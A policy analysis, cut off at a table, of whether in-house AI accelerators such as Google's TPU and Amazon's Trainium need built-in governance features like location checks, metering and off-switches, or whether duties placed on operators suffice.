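# Whether in-house AI accelerators that are never sold need built-in governance features

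## In-house accelerators and the features proposed for AI chips

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. Companies use accelerators to train AI models and then to run them, which is called inference. The best-known accelerators are merchant chips, which Nvidia and AMD design and sell to other companies. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta buy merchant chips in large numbers, but each also designs in-house accelerators, which it installs in its own data centers. Google has the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), Amazon has Trainium, Microsoft has Maia and Meta has MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator).

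Researchers and legislators have proposed that AI chips include built-in functions that would let a government or other outside party verify where a chip is or limit what it does. The proposals mostly concern merchant chips, which their designer no longer controls after selling them, whereas Google still controls the TPUs in its own data centers. It is an open question whether chips like these TPUs need the same functions, because the law could instead place duties on the operator, the company that runs the data center and controls its chips.

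### Who designs, makes, holds and uses the chips

Companies own their in-house accelerators, but outside firms manufacture the chips and share most of the design work. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates the custom chips of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), a trade-press survey. According to the *Methodology* for chip-sales estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the world's AI computing power, Google draws up the TPU's high-level architecture, Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, and Google then buys the TPUs from Broadcom. Amazon's design house, Annapurna Labs, develops Trainium with help from Marvell and Alchip. Marvell also works with Microsoft on Maia, and Meta is a Broadcom customer. Broadcom and Marvell together have roughly 95% of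 this co-design business, according to Tom's Hardware.

An in-house accelerator passes through several other companies before it reaches the data center. The designer's custody (continuous physical and administrative control of the chip) in practice begins at delivery, so it does not protect against tampering or theft earlier in the supply chain.

After delivery, a merchant chip often goes to a server assembler first, then perhaps to a distributor, and only then to the company that will run it, so the seller may have to estimate who the end customer is. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates, about 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its last fiscal year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, but Nvidia estimated that 76% of the data-center part of that revenue traced back to end customers in the United States and Europe. An in-house accelerator, by contrast, has one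 owner. Epoch AI attributes every TPU through 2025 to Google and knows of no direct sales of Trainium to outsiders, though it expects the AI developer Anthropic to buy TPUs outright in 2026.

An accelerator with one owner can have many users. Google rents its sixth-generation TPU, Trillium, to cloud customers for $2.70 per chip-hour on demand. By October 2025, Amazon had roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic at a single Indiana campus, and that month Anthropic also committed to up to one million TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A renter cannot take the chip away but can train a model on it, which is what matters for some regulatory purposes.

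### The four families

The four chip families differ in what their makers use them for and who else can access them. The last column gives total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules.

| Family | Generation | Main use | Can outsiders rent it? | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU (Google) | Ironwood, the seventh generation | Training and inference | Yes, through Google Cloud | 36,912 |
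| Trainium (Amazon) | Trainium3, generally available since December 2025 | Training and inference | Yes, through Amazon's cloud | About 20,100 |
| Maia (Microsoft) | Maia 200, in service since January 2026 | Inference | Indirectly: Microsoft runs OpenAI's models and its own Copilot on it | About 40,000 |
| MTIA (Meta) | MTIA 200 in service; MTIA 400 announced in March 2026 | Inference for Facebook and Instagram, including recommendation | No: Meta has no cloud division | 48,000 or 72,000 (MTIA 400) |

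The TPU figure is based on speeds from Google's documentation, and the other three figures are based on speeds from Tom's Hardware. All of these speeds are theoretical peaks. New generations also arrive quickly. Amazon has announced Trainium4 for late 2026 or early 2027, and Meta plans a new MTIA chip roughly every six months.

"Main use" is the least reliable column. Google's launch post, *Ironwood* (April 2025), presented the chip as a TPU for the age of inference. By November, when Google announced general availability, it was also describing the chip as a product for large-scale training and complex reinforcement learning, according to insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025). A rule that was more lenient toward "inference chips" would therefore depend on a label that the maker can change. Meta says that its own chips handle inference while Nvidia's handle the training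 of its most advanced models. A good part of Meta's inference work is probably recommendation, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the systems that pick posts and advertisements among the company's significant uses of AI computing. But Meta chose this division of labor, and its MTIA 400 has a higher TPP than Ironwood.

The formula for TPP is short:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

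The bit length is the number of bits that represent each number in the calculation. Shorter numbers are less precise and faster to multiply, so a chip's raw speed depends on which format its maker chooses to advertise, and multiplying by the bit length puts the formats on one scale. (The export rule itself writes the first factor as twice the number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, since each step is one multiplication and one addition. Published chip speeds normally count both already.)

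Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists peak speeds of 4,614 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 2,307 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying each figure by its bit length gives 36,912 in both cases. Halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the choice of format therefore mostly does not matter.

A chip's TPP sometimes depends on which number format is used to calculate it. Google's older v5p chip runs at 459 trillion operations per second in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats, because it only emulates the 8-bit one, so its TPP is 7,344 at 16 bits and half that at 8 bits. MTIA 400's TPP is higher at lower precision, rising from 48,000 at 8 bits (6,000 trillion operations per second) to 72,000 at 4 bits (18,000 trillion). The export rule uses the highest TPP a chip can reach, which would put MTIA 400 at 72,000.

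Epoch AI rates Ironwood at about 2.3 times the speed of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. That implies a TPP of around 16,000 for the H100, which is lower than every TPP figure in the table. A law that covered the H100 because of its TPP would therefore also cover these in-house chips, unless it exempted them.

TPP measures the performance of a single chip, but developers train large models on many chips. Google links up to 9,216 Ironwood chips in one pod, with a combined peak of 42.5 quintillion 8-bit operations per second. A customs officer can use a single chip's rating, but a regulator who wants to know about large training runs has to count the chips and ask how the operator has connected them.

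### How much of the world's computing power is in-house

In-house accelerators make up roughly a quarter of AI computing capacity, though this estimate is quite uncertain. It is based on Epoch AI's data on who owns which chips, which covers chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips.

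Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. TPUs make up almost 4 million of Google's holding (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). TPUs therefore provide about a fifth of the world's AI computing power, or between 16% and 22% if the estimates for other chips are right.

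Amazon's chips add less than Google's. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI counts about 1.5 Trainium2 chips as one H100, so these equal about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or about 5% of the total. Amazon's older chips might add another 0.2 million. Together, Google's and Amazon's own chips come to about 5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. Google's total computing power happens to be nearly the same, but about a quarter of it comes from chips Google bought. The combined figure for Google's and Amazon's own chips leaves out Trainium3, for which Epoch AI had too little evidence to build a model. It also leaves out Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA because, according to Epoch AI, those companies produce far fewer chips of their own than Google and Amazon do. The true share is therefore probably a little higher.

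The published interval may understate how unsure outsiders should be. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records two large revisions in early 2026. In January, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36% after experts persuaded it that Google moves production to each new generation faster than previously assumed. Without that change, the April figure would have been below 3 million, outside Epoch AI's current interval. In March, Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

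Epoch AI made the second revision because Amazon published a number, which showed that the estimate of 2.5 million was too high by a factor of about 1.8. Epoch AI had based that estimate on satellite images of data centers, company statements and analysts' reports. Google still publishes no number, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue, guesses how much of it comes from Google, and divides by an estimated price per TPU (between $9,800 and $14,700 for Ironwood). Nvidia sells to many customers and has announced its volumes, which it has an interest in doing. Chips that never go on the market leave much less evidence of how many exist. Any plan to oversee in-house fleets from outside has to begin with this problem, since the number of chips is about the simplest fact a regulator could want.

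The in-house share is much smaller than the same companies' total share. The five largest US data-center companies, or hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. TPUs provide around three quarters of Google's computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while the other four rely mostly on Nvidia. Subtracting the in-house share, about a quarter of the world's total, from 71% leaves around 45% as merchant chips in these five companies' data centers.

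The argument from custody excuses TPUs from built-in governance features because Google controls the building that houses them. The same reasoning applies to Nvidia chips in that building, at least until Google resells them. A legal duty on the operator would cover both kinds of chip, whereas an exemption for in-house accelerators would cover only the TPUs.

Tom's Hardware cites projections that shipments of custom AI chips will grow by 44.6% in 2026 and those of merchant GPUs by 16.1%. That would raise the in-house share of AI chips, although every TPU that Google or Broadcom sells to an outside customer lowers it.

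### The features on offer

Proposals for chip-level governance features differ a great deal in detail, but five functions recur:

- **Location verification** is any method of confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is, from on-site inspection to timing a signed reply.
- **Remote attestation** is a signed statement from the hardware about its identity and the software it is running, which a distant party can check.
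- **Usage metering** is a record, kept by the chip itself, of how much computing it has done.
- **Licensing** means that the chip works at full capacity only while it holds a valid permission, which an outside party issues for a limited time or a limited amount of computing.
- **An off-switch** lets an outside party disable the chip from a distance.

Location verification, attestation and metering give an outsider information. Operators are likely to resist licensing and off-switches much harder, because with those features the outsider also gains power over the machine.

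### Three purposes

People want these features for different purposes, and the case for putting them on an in-house accelerator may be good for some and poor for others. The purposes differ mainly in who has to be convinced and who might be lying.

The first purpose is to stop diversion, the movement of chips to users whom export law bars from having them. The features have to convince the exporting country's government, which worries about buyers, resellers and shell companies. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware reached mainland China in breach of US controls in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for what Chinese customers have bought through official channels since 2022 is 400,000. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. In building the estimate, Epoch AI assumed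 that hyperscalers do not leak chips, so the estimate is not evidence that they don't. The better argument that in-house chips will not be diverted is that they have no resellers, and a missing rack of TPUs would be a theft from Google, which Google has its own reasons to notice.

Even if a company keeps custody of its chips, a user barred from buying them can still be free to rent them. As of early 2026, US export controls allowed Chinese companies to rent leading American chips from data centers outside China, and some reportedly did. If the law came to forbid this, location verification would not help enforce it, because the chips would be where the operator said they were while serving a prohibited customer. Know-your-customer checks would help, since they require a supplier to establish who its customer is and who owns or controls it.

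A government overseeing domestic AI development wants to know who is training which models within its borders and with how much computing power, perhaps because it requires safety tests for models trained with more than a certain amount. The location of the chips is rarely in dispute. The difficulty is that some chip operators, such as Google and Meta, also develop AI models, so a rule requiring operators to report on their customers would have to make these companies report on themselves. Outsiders currently know little about how such companies use their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025. It cannot narrow the range because it does not know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and other uses.

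The remaining purpose is to verify agreements between states. Suppose two governments promise each other not to train models above a certain size. Each has to show the other that its companies are complying, but the other has no reason to trust the operator, its regulator, or possibly the chip's designer. A domestic law offers little assurance, since a foreign state cannot enforce it and may suspect that the government that wrote it is willing to let companies break it. Signed evidence from hardware looks more attractive for this purpose than for any other, but it is also hardest to trust here because the company under suspicion designed the hardware.

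### The question and the positions on it

The question is whether a company that designs, keeps and runs its own accelerators should have to build governance features into the chips, or whether obligations on the company as operator can serve the same purpose.

One position is that every accelerator above some level of performance should carry the features, whoever designed it and wherever it is. The argument is that operators can conceal things, chips can change owners later, and a rule that exempted Google's fleet would leave out about a fifth of the world's computing power.

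Opponents argue that the law should regulate the operator instead. They see special hardware as a substitute for control that someone has lost, which is unnecessary here because the operator already has physical and administrative control of the chips. A government can therefore require the operator to identify its customers, report its large clusters, keep records and admit auditors, and can punish it if it does not.

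A conditional exemption is a middle option. An in-house accelerator could go without the features while its designer keeps custody of it, but would have to meet the full requirements once the designer sells it or hands it over. The appeal of this option depends on how reliably designers keep custody in practice, and on whether anyone outside the company would notice when custody ended.

Few authors have addressed in-house accelerators directly, so the positions described here are partly assembled from arguments about exported chips or about cloud companies in general. Some of the people who made those arguments might not extend them to in-house accelerators. For example, someone who wants location verification on GPUs bound for Malaysia has not taken a position on a TPU that stays in Iowa. A person could also consistently hold different positions for the three purposes, such as relying on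 operator obligations to prevent diversion but wanting attestation in the hardware for a treaty.

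## The case for features on every accelerator

Researchers who propose hardware-enabled mechanisms, their usual name for chip-level governance features, mostly write about AI chips in general and do not discuss whether in-house accelerators should be exempt. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have started to design chips, and they warn against tailoring the features too closely to today's most common chips. They suggest that less dangerous hardware, such as gaming GPUs, could be exempt, but their warning would have little point if in-house accelerators were exempt too.

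### Why a rule might cover every chip

A rule that applied only to merchant chips would leave out about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity. It could leave out an even larger share of frontier training, the training of the most capable models. O'Gara and colleagues give three examples of frontier models, one each from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the first two developers have access to large numbers of in-house accelerators. Outsiders cannot quantify the share of frontier training because they don't know how these companies divide their chips between training and other work. The gap could also grow once the rule took effect, since a developer that disliked the features could rent TPUs or Trainium instead of Nvidia chips.

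The usual alternative to a hardware feature is a report from the company, which the company can falsify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported computing figures. None has set up an independent technical way to check them. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, but the regulator depends on the developer for that number.

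*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a developer with its own data center could cheat by claiming that 80% of its computing went to inference and 20% to training, when the whole data center was working on one large training run. A cloud provider might catch a customer who tried this, because it can see the tight connections between machines that a large training run needs, but a developer that runs its own data center has no provider to catch it.

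A feature built into an accelerator also works the same way whoever owns the chip. A meter, for example, keeps counting after the chip is sold, whereas a reporting duty has to pass to each new owner, and a regulator that misses a sale loses track of the chip. However, the conclusions an outsider can draw from the count depend on who designed the meter and who controls the keys that sign its readings.

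Supporters add that governments have to act early because nobody can add circuits to a finished chip. This limit applies to only one of the four methods Petrie and Aarne describe for equipping an accelerator: building the function into the chip or its circuit board. That method is the most secure but also the slowest, taking an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years before the new hardware displaces the old in frontier development. Existing chips can still be equipped by attaching a separate component, changing the firmware (the low-level code on the device's own processors), or running software on the server that manages the chip. These methods mostly need help from the chip's designer, the data center's operator or both. For an in-house accelerator, these are the same company, so retrofitting is simpler if that company is willing and very hard if it isn't.

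### Location checks

Location verification is the most mature of the proposed features and the least useful on a chip that stays with its designer.

The usual method is to time a signed reply. A landmark server, whose position the verifier already knows, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with a private key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the distance *d* is at most half of what the signal could cover in that time:

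d ≤ v × t / 2

Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km in one millisecond, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the server sends its request puts the chip within about 150 km of the server. Light in optical fiber travels at roughly 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 100 km. A verifier can rely on the smaller figure only if it is sure the signal traveled entirely by fiber. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so a suspicious verifier should use 150 km.

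Export enforcement needs only a rough location. If a chip that should be in Malaysia answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km from the server, and the closest part of the Chinese mainland is about 2,000 km away. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the regulator could assume a chip is in a forbidden location unless its replies rule that out.

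The operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. However, some methods convert delay into distance using typical internet speeds instead of the physical limit, so a private fiber line could make a chip seem closer than it is. Copying the chip's private key would be more damaging, because an owner who could read the key could load it onto a second device in Malaysia, which would answer the challenges while the real chip was somewhere else.

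Location verification would cost little compared with the billions of dollars spent on the largest data centers. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen landmark servers. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, expects that 100 to 500 servers would be needed at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using landmark servers rented from Google's cloud.

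Nvidia has since put location checks into use. In December 2025 it confirmed that it had built software that locates its chips using their security functions and the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*. Installing the software was optional. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that this made it a weak defense against smuggling, since smugglers would choose not to install it.

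About a year later, Nvidia made its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* connects the requirement to audits by the US Commerce Department. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is enough to count as deployment, although the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

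*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, goes much further than Nvidia. It proposes that governments could require every new AI chip to prove its location in order to work, through an always-on, tamper-resistant mechanism. Nvidia says it cannot disable its chips remotely, and Ansari rates strongly tamper-resistant location hardware as still needing research and development.

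The same test could work on a TPU in one of Google's own data centers, but it would only prove that the chip was within some distance of a landmark server, which hardly anyone doubts. *The Closing Window* contrasts "easily trackable hyperscalers" with the many small buyers that worry its authors, and it recommends that small buyers rent computing power from large data centers instead of owning chips. So even people who want location tracking on all new chips consider those held by companies like Google easy to track.

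Location checks are worth having on an in-house accelerator mainly because its designer may later sell it or move it abroad. Adding them is cheap if the chip already contains a protected private key, since firmware can supply most of the rest. Transformer reports that Nvidia resists a legal mandate because it fears losing the trust of overseas customers, and a company that sells no chips has less reason for that fear. But the possibility of a future sale is only a modest argument for requiring the checks on every accelerator. For chips that stay where they are, supporters have to base their case on features that reveal what the chips are doing.

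### Metering a chip and metering a pod

A meter is useful to outsiders only if they can trust its readings. In the method O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip counts some sign of activity, such as clock cycles, and signs each reading with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the reading came from that chip and that nobody changed it afterwards.

Signed readings from an in-house accelerator would make it hard for the operator to understate the work its metered chips had done. They would not cover any chips the operator had left off its list. They also would not reveal the false split between training and inference that Petrie and Aarne describe, because the total work is the same whether 20% or 100% of it is training.

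Catching that lie requires evidence of the kind of work being done. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier that looks for signs of training in nine readings taken once a second. These include processor and memory activity, power draw, temperature and the amount of data the chip exchanges with the rest of the server. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation provides these readings without measurably slowing the work, and they reveal nothing directly about the customer's code or data. An earlier scheme that reads more detailed counters slows the work by a factor of at least 13.

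Merchant chips already provide these readings, but the readings are far from reliable enough for governance. Ansari notes that operators can reach the existing performance counters through firmware, and that chipmakers designed the counters for debugging, not to withstand tampering. Earlier classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperated. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had systematically tested how accurate such classifiers are when an operator disguises the work. A meter that the chip's owner cannot falsify exists only as a design. Google would also have to provide equivalent readings for TPUs, since the nine readings come from Nvidia's management software.

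The way Google connects TPUs affects what a meter should measure, because a reading from one chip means little to a regulator. A dedicated network joins up to 9,216 Ironwood chips into a pod that works as one large machine. At peak 16-bit speed, a single Ironwood chip would take 137 years to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, while a full pod would take about five and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they reach only part of the peak speed.

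The pod is the more natural unit. O'Gara and colleagues say that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s to train a model. Epoch AI counts one Ironwood chip as 2.3 H100s, so 100,000 H100s equal about 43,000 Ironwood chips, or roughly five pods. A regulator could get a fair picture of a run that size from five pod-level totals if it also knew which pods had worked together. If several customers shared a pod, the totals would have to be broken down by customer.

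Some authors want to limit how chips connect as well as count what they do. In the "fixed set" approach, chips exchange data quickly within an approved pod but only slowly with anything outside it, so the owner cannot combine many pods to train a large model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 128 chips as an example of a pod large enough for efficient inference. A full pod of Google's Ironwood chips is 72 times that size. Approving pods of that size would still allow substantial training, whereas a limit of 128 chips would force Google to break up the network that makes its pods useful.

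Connection limits may also become less effective. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Ansari also rates limits built into the chips as speculative. Distributed training complicates metering too, because it makes it harder to tell which chips took part in a run.

### Licenses and off-switches

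A chip that meters its own computing can also enforce a limit on it through licenses. The regulator signs a digital license for a certain amount of computing, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that its owner cannot alter. The chip counts down as it computes, and when the allowance runs out, it stops or slows until it receives another license. O'Gara and colleagues describe two safeguards. Each license carries a serial number, so the owner cannot use it twice, and identifies one chip, so the owner cannot share it among several. Ansari describes one scheme in which an unlicensed GPU runs at 1% of its normal performance.

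Intel's On Demand product already lets customers buy licenses that unlock functions in chips they own. This shows that licensing can work commercially, but a customer trying to get features for free is a much weaker opponent than a company or state trying to train a forbidden model.

Petrie and Aarne think that new firmware might add licensing to existing accelerators. They are concerned about voltage glitching, an attack in which someone disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment it checks a signature, so that a false signature passes. The attack requires physical access to the chip, which the operator of an in-house accelerator always has.

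*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that would be harder to defeat. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential operation such as addition or the routing of data. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the regulator. The regulator returns a license that is valid only for that number. After checking the license, the block adds to its allowance and subtracts one each time the operation runs. The operation stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

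The chip therefore shuts down unless someone keeps renewing its permission. Petrie chose this because a regulator has no reliable way to send an "off" signal to an offline chip in an unknown location. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks of under 40,000 transistors each would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. But the design exists only on paper, and a fault in the blocks could stop legitimate work.

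Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a similar idea, a worldwide "pause button" for AI training, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Their plan includes caps that would automatically stop a chip once a training run passed a set number of operations. They acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

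Licenses and off-switches give a regulator leverage, though they prove little by themselves. Petrie and Aarne suggest making each new license conditional on evidence that the operator has followed the rules, so that a company that stopped admitting auditors would eventually run out of computing power. This would be faster and more certain than suing the company.

It is less clear how much an off-switch would add for a TPU in the United States. The government can already order Google to shut down a data center, and Google cannot easily hide or move one. Petrie calls direct physical control of data centers the most straightforward way to govern AI, and presents the off-switch as an answer to theft, diversion and places with little oversight. The case for an off-switch is stronger if several governments must jointly approve the chips' use, because no single country's courts could give all of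 them that power.

A TPU pod would also complicate licensing. Petrie and Aarne note that when one chip fails in a grid like Google's, it is hard to route data around it. A chip that stopped because its license had expired would presumably cause the same problem, so a regulator would probably do better to renew the licenses for a whole pod at once.

### A sealed processor that checks agreed rules

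The most ambitious proposal is Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" checks whether the accelerator's work complies with agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both makes tampering visible or, in a stricter version, permanently disables the accelerator when someone tries to break in. The operator can then show outsiders a signed certificate of compliance without revealing its model or data. The rules can change later only if enough of the designated parties approve.

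In the version they favor, the guarantee processor sits on the path that data takes into and out of the accelerator. From there it could count the operations that went into a particular model, which a simple meter cannot do. Every batch of data sent between accelerators carries a log of which accelerators contributed to it and how many operations each had performed. The receiving processor merges this log with its own and keeps the highest figure for each accelerator.

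Logging each accelerator in a separate entry prevents double counting. Suppose that accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. With separate entries, the log shows the correct total of 3,000. For a cluster of a million accelerators, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small next to the data that accelerators normally exchange.

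A developer might try to hide earlier work by importing a half-trained model disguised as ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or make the developer wait before using it. If each run were capped at 10^26 operations, with a three-month wait between runs, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by restarting.

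This feature could be the most useful one on an in-house accelerator. If a developer claimed that 80% of its data center was doing inference when all of it was training one model, the model's log would list accelerators throughout the building. The design also treats the accelerator as a black box, so Google could keep most details of the TPU secret. TPUs perform a fairly short list of mathematical operations, which should make it easier for a guarantee processor to redo a random sample of the work and compare the results.

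The TPU's network is less convenient. Petrie and Aarne would prefer to put the guarantee processor in the network card, which connects a server to the wider data center. But TPUs in a pod exchange data over their own dedicated network, so a processor in the network card would probably miss much of the traffic inside the pod. The whole pod could instead be sealed as one unit, with checks on what goes in and out. Petrie and Aarne say that larger enclosures are easier to deploy, and that in the extreme case the enclosure could be the whole data center. But the more chips an enclosure holds, the more often someone has to open it for repairs. Spare chips would make repairs less frequent, but the TPUs are connected in a grid, which makes it harder to route around broken ones.

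Most of flexHEG has not been built yet. A prototype measures power use, but the full system needs, among other things, an enclosure that can protect chips giving off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne propose a research program of $10 million to $100 million and think deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing data centers. They expect replacing custom network equipment to be costly for large cloud companies. Ansari, writing a year later, still rates flexHEG as requiring research and development, and notes that nobody has published how much it would slow the accelerator down.

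Petrie and Aarne designed flexHEG for international agreements, in which there may be no company or agency that every government would trust with a close view of its AI program. On that reasoning, the best case for building a guarantee processor into a TPU is that a foreign government may one day need to believe Google's claims about the chip. For domestic regulation, Petrie and Aarne suggest that trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could sometimes instead verify how developers use accelerators. The domestic case for built-in features therefore depends on whether Google can act as a trusted intermediary when it is also the developer.

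## The case for regulating the operator instead

Supporters of operator obligations see built-in features as a substitute for a responsible party. A chip that is sold can change owners several times, and a government that finds it missing may not know whom to question or fine. A function inside the chip gives the government some control even when it cannot identify the owner. Google is the known owner of the TPUs in its data centers and has staff, buildings and licenses to lose, so the government can give its orders to Google.

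Google can already do much of what the proposed features would do. It decides which programs run on which chips, it can measure how much power they use, and it can cut off a user. It can also report information that a meter inside a chip could not record, since the meter could at best count the operations that went into training a model. For example, US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report who held the finished models, how they protected them and what their safety tests had found.

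A dishonest Google might falsify the TPU's readings as well as its own reports, because it designs the chip and has constant physical access to it. This weakens the usual objection to regulating the operator, which is that Google might lie.

The argument is weaker on punishment, which deters a company only if the government has a fair chance of catching it. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

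p × F > G

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from cheating. If inspectors would catch one violation in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. The government can make *F* much larger for Google than for a shell company, which has few assets to seize. However, a lead in AI could be worth a great deal, and raising *p* takes inspectors or evidence that the company cannot fake.

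### What a compute provider can do

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give the fullest account of what operators could contribute. They argue that compute providers, the companies that supply computing power for AI, should act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Banks already do something similar when they verify customers' identities and act against money laundering, as do airlines when they check passengers' names and refuse boarding to some. They propose four roles for compute providers: securing, record keeping, verification and enforcement.

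Securing means protecting the data center with guards, locks, firewalls and up-to-date firmware so nobody can steal the models inside. Heim and colleagues think good current practice by both the provider and its customer would stop most opportunistic attackers but would almost certainly fail against state hackers. They therefore recommend stricter standards for data centers that can train frontier models.

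Record keeping means storing information about customers and the computing power they use. Providers already do this to bill customers and detect fraud. After an incident, the records could help investigators trace a harmful model to its developer.

In verification, the provider checks what the customer claims. Suppose a developer has to notify the government before any training run above a certain size, and a customer says it is only training several small models. The provider would check whether the customer's pattern of use fits that claim and report any mismatch.

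A provider would enforce the rules by restricting the customer's access to chips. It could withhold a large cluster until the developer proved that it had notified the government, or slow or stop a suspicious job during an investigation. Providers already have the technical means to close a customer's account, but not yet to block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

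Most of this relies on information that providers can see without reading customers' content. They know who pays, which chips each customer has reserved and for how long. They also monitor power use and network traffic to maintain the machines, and some record how busy each chip's processor and memory are. Heim and colleagues based this account on privacy policies, published data and interviews with six commercial providers. A customer could give a false name but would find it very hard to hide how many chips it used.

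The number of chips and the hours of use are enough for a rough estimate of computing:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization

Five Ironwood pods hold 46,080 chips with a combined 16-bit peak of about 1.06 × 10^20 operations per second, so they could perform at most 8.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the chips averaged 34% of peak speed, the utilization that Heim and colleagues assume in one of their examples, the total would be about 2.8 × 10^26. That is nearly three times the 10^26 operations at which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a training run. But the customer could have divided those operations among many small models, so the total is only an upper limit for any one model.

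Finding out what the customer did with the chips is harder. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider ask the customer to declare the purpose of any very large job, then compare the declaration with the job's technical pattern. Frontier training tends to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Classifiers have reached 95% accuracy, but researchers tested them mostly on jobs they had run themselves, and on only a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

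Heim and colleagues admit other limits. Customers could disguise their jobs, though this would make training less efficient, and new training methods will change the patterns classifiers look for. A developer could split one run among several providers, but they think a well-chosen threshold would make this difficult. Each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold were just above the size of current models, hiding a next-generation run would take more than ten providers. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules, so the scheme would eventually need international agreement.

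Heim and colleagues intend provider duties to complement the regulation of developers. They don't claim these duties would make hardware features unnecessary, and they hope security functions in chips will one day let customers prove facts about their work without revealing their code. Replacing built-in features with operator obligations would therefore go further than they propose.

### Seven duties for an in-house fleet

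For a company that runs its own accelerators, the four roles amount to about seven duties. Governments have required or proposed a version of most of them.

| Duty | Closest legal version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Register large clusters | US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 |
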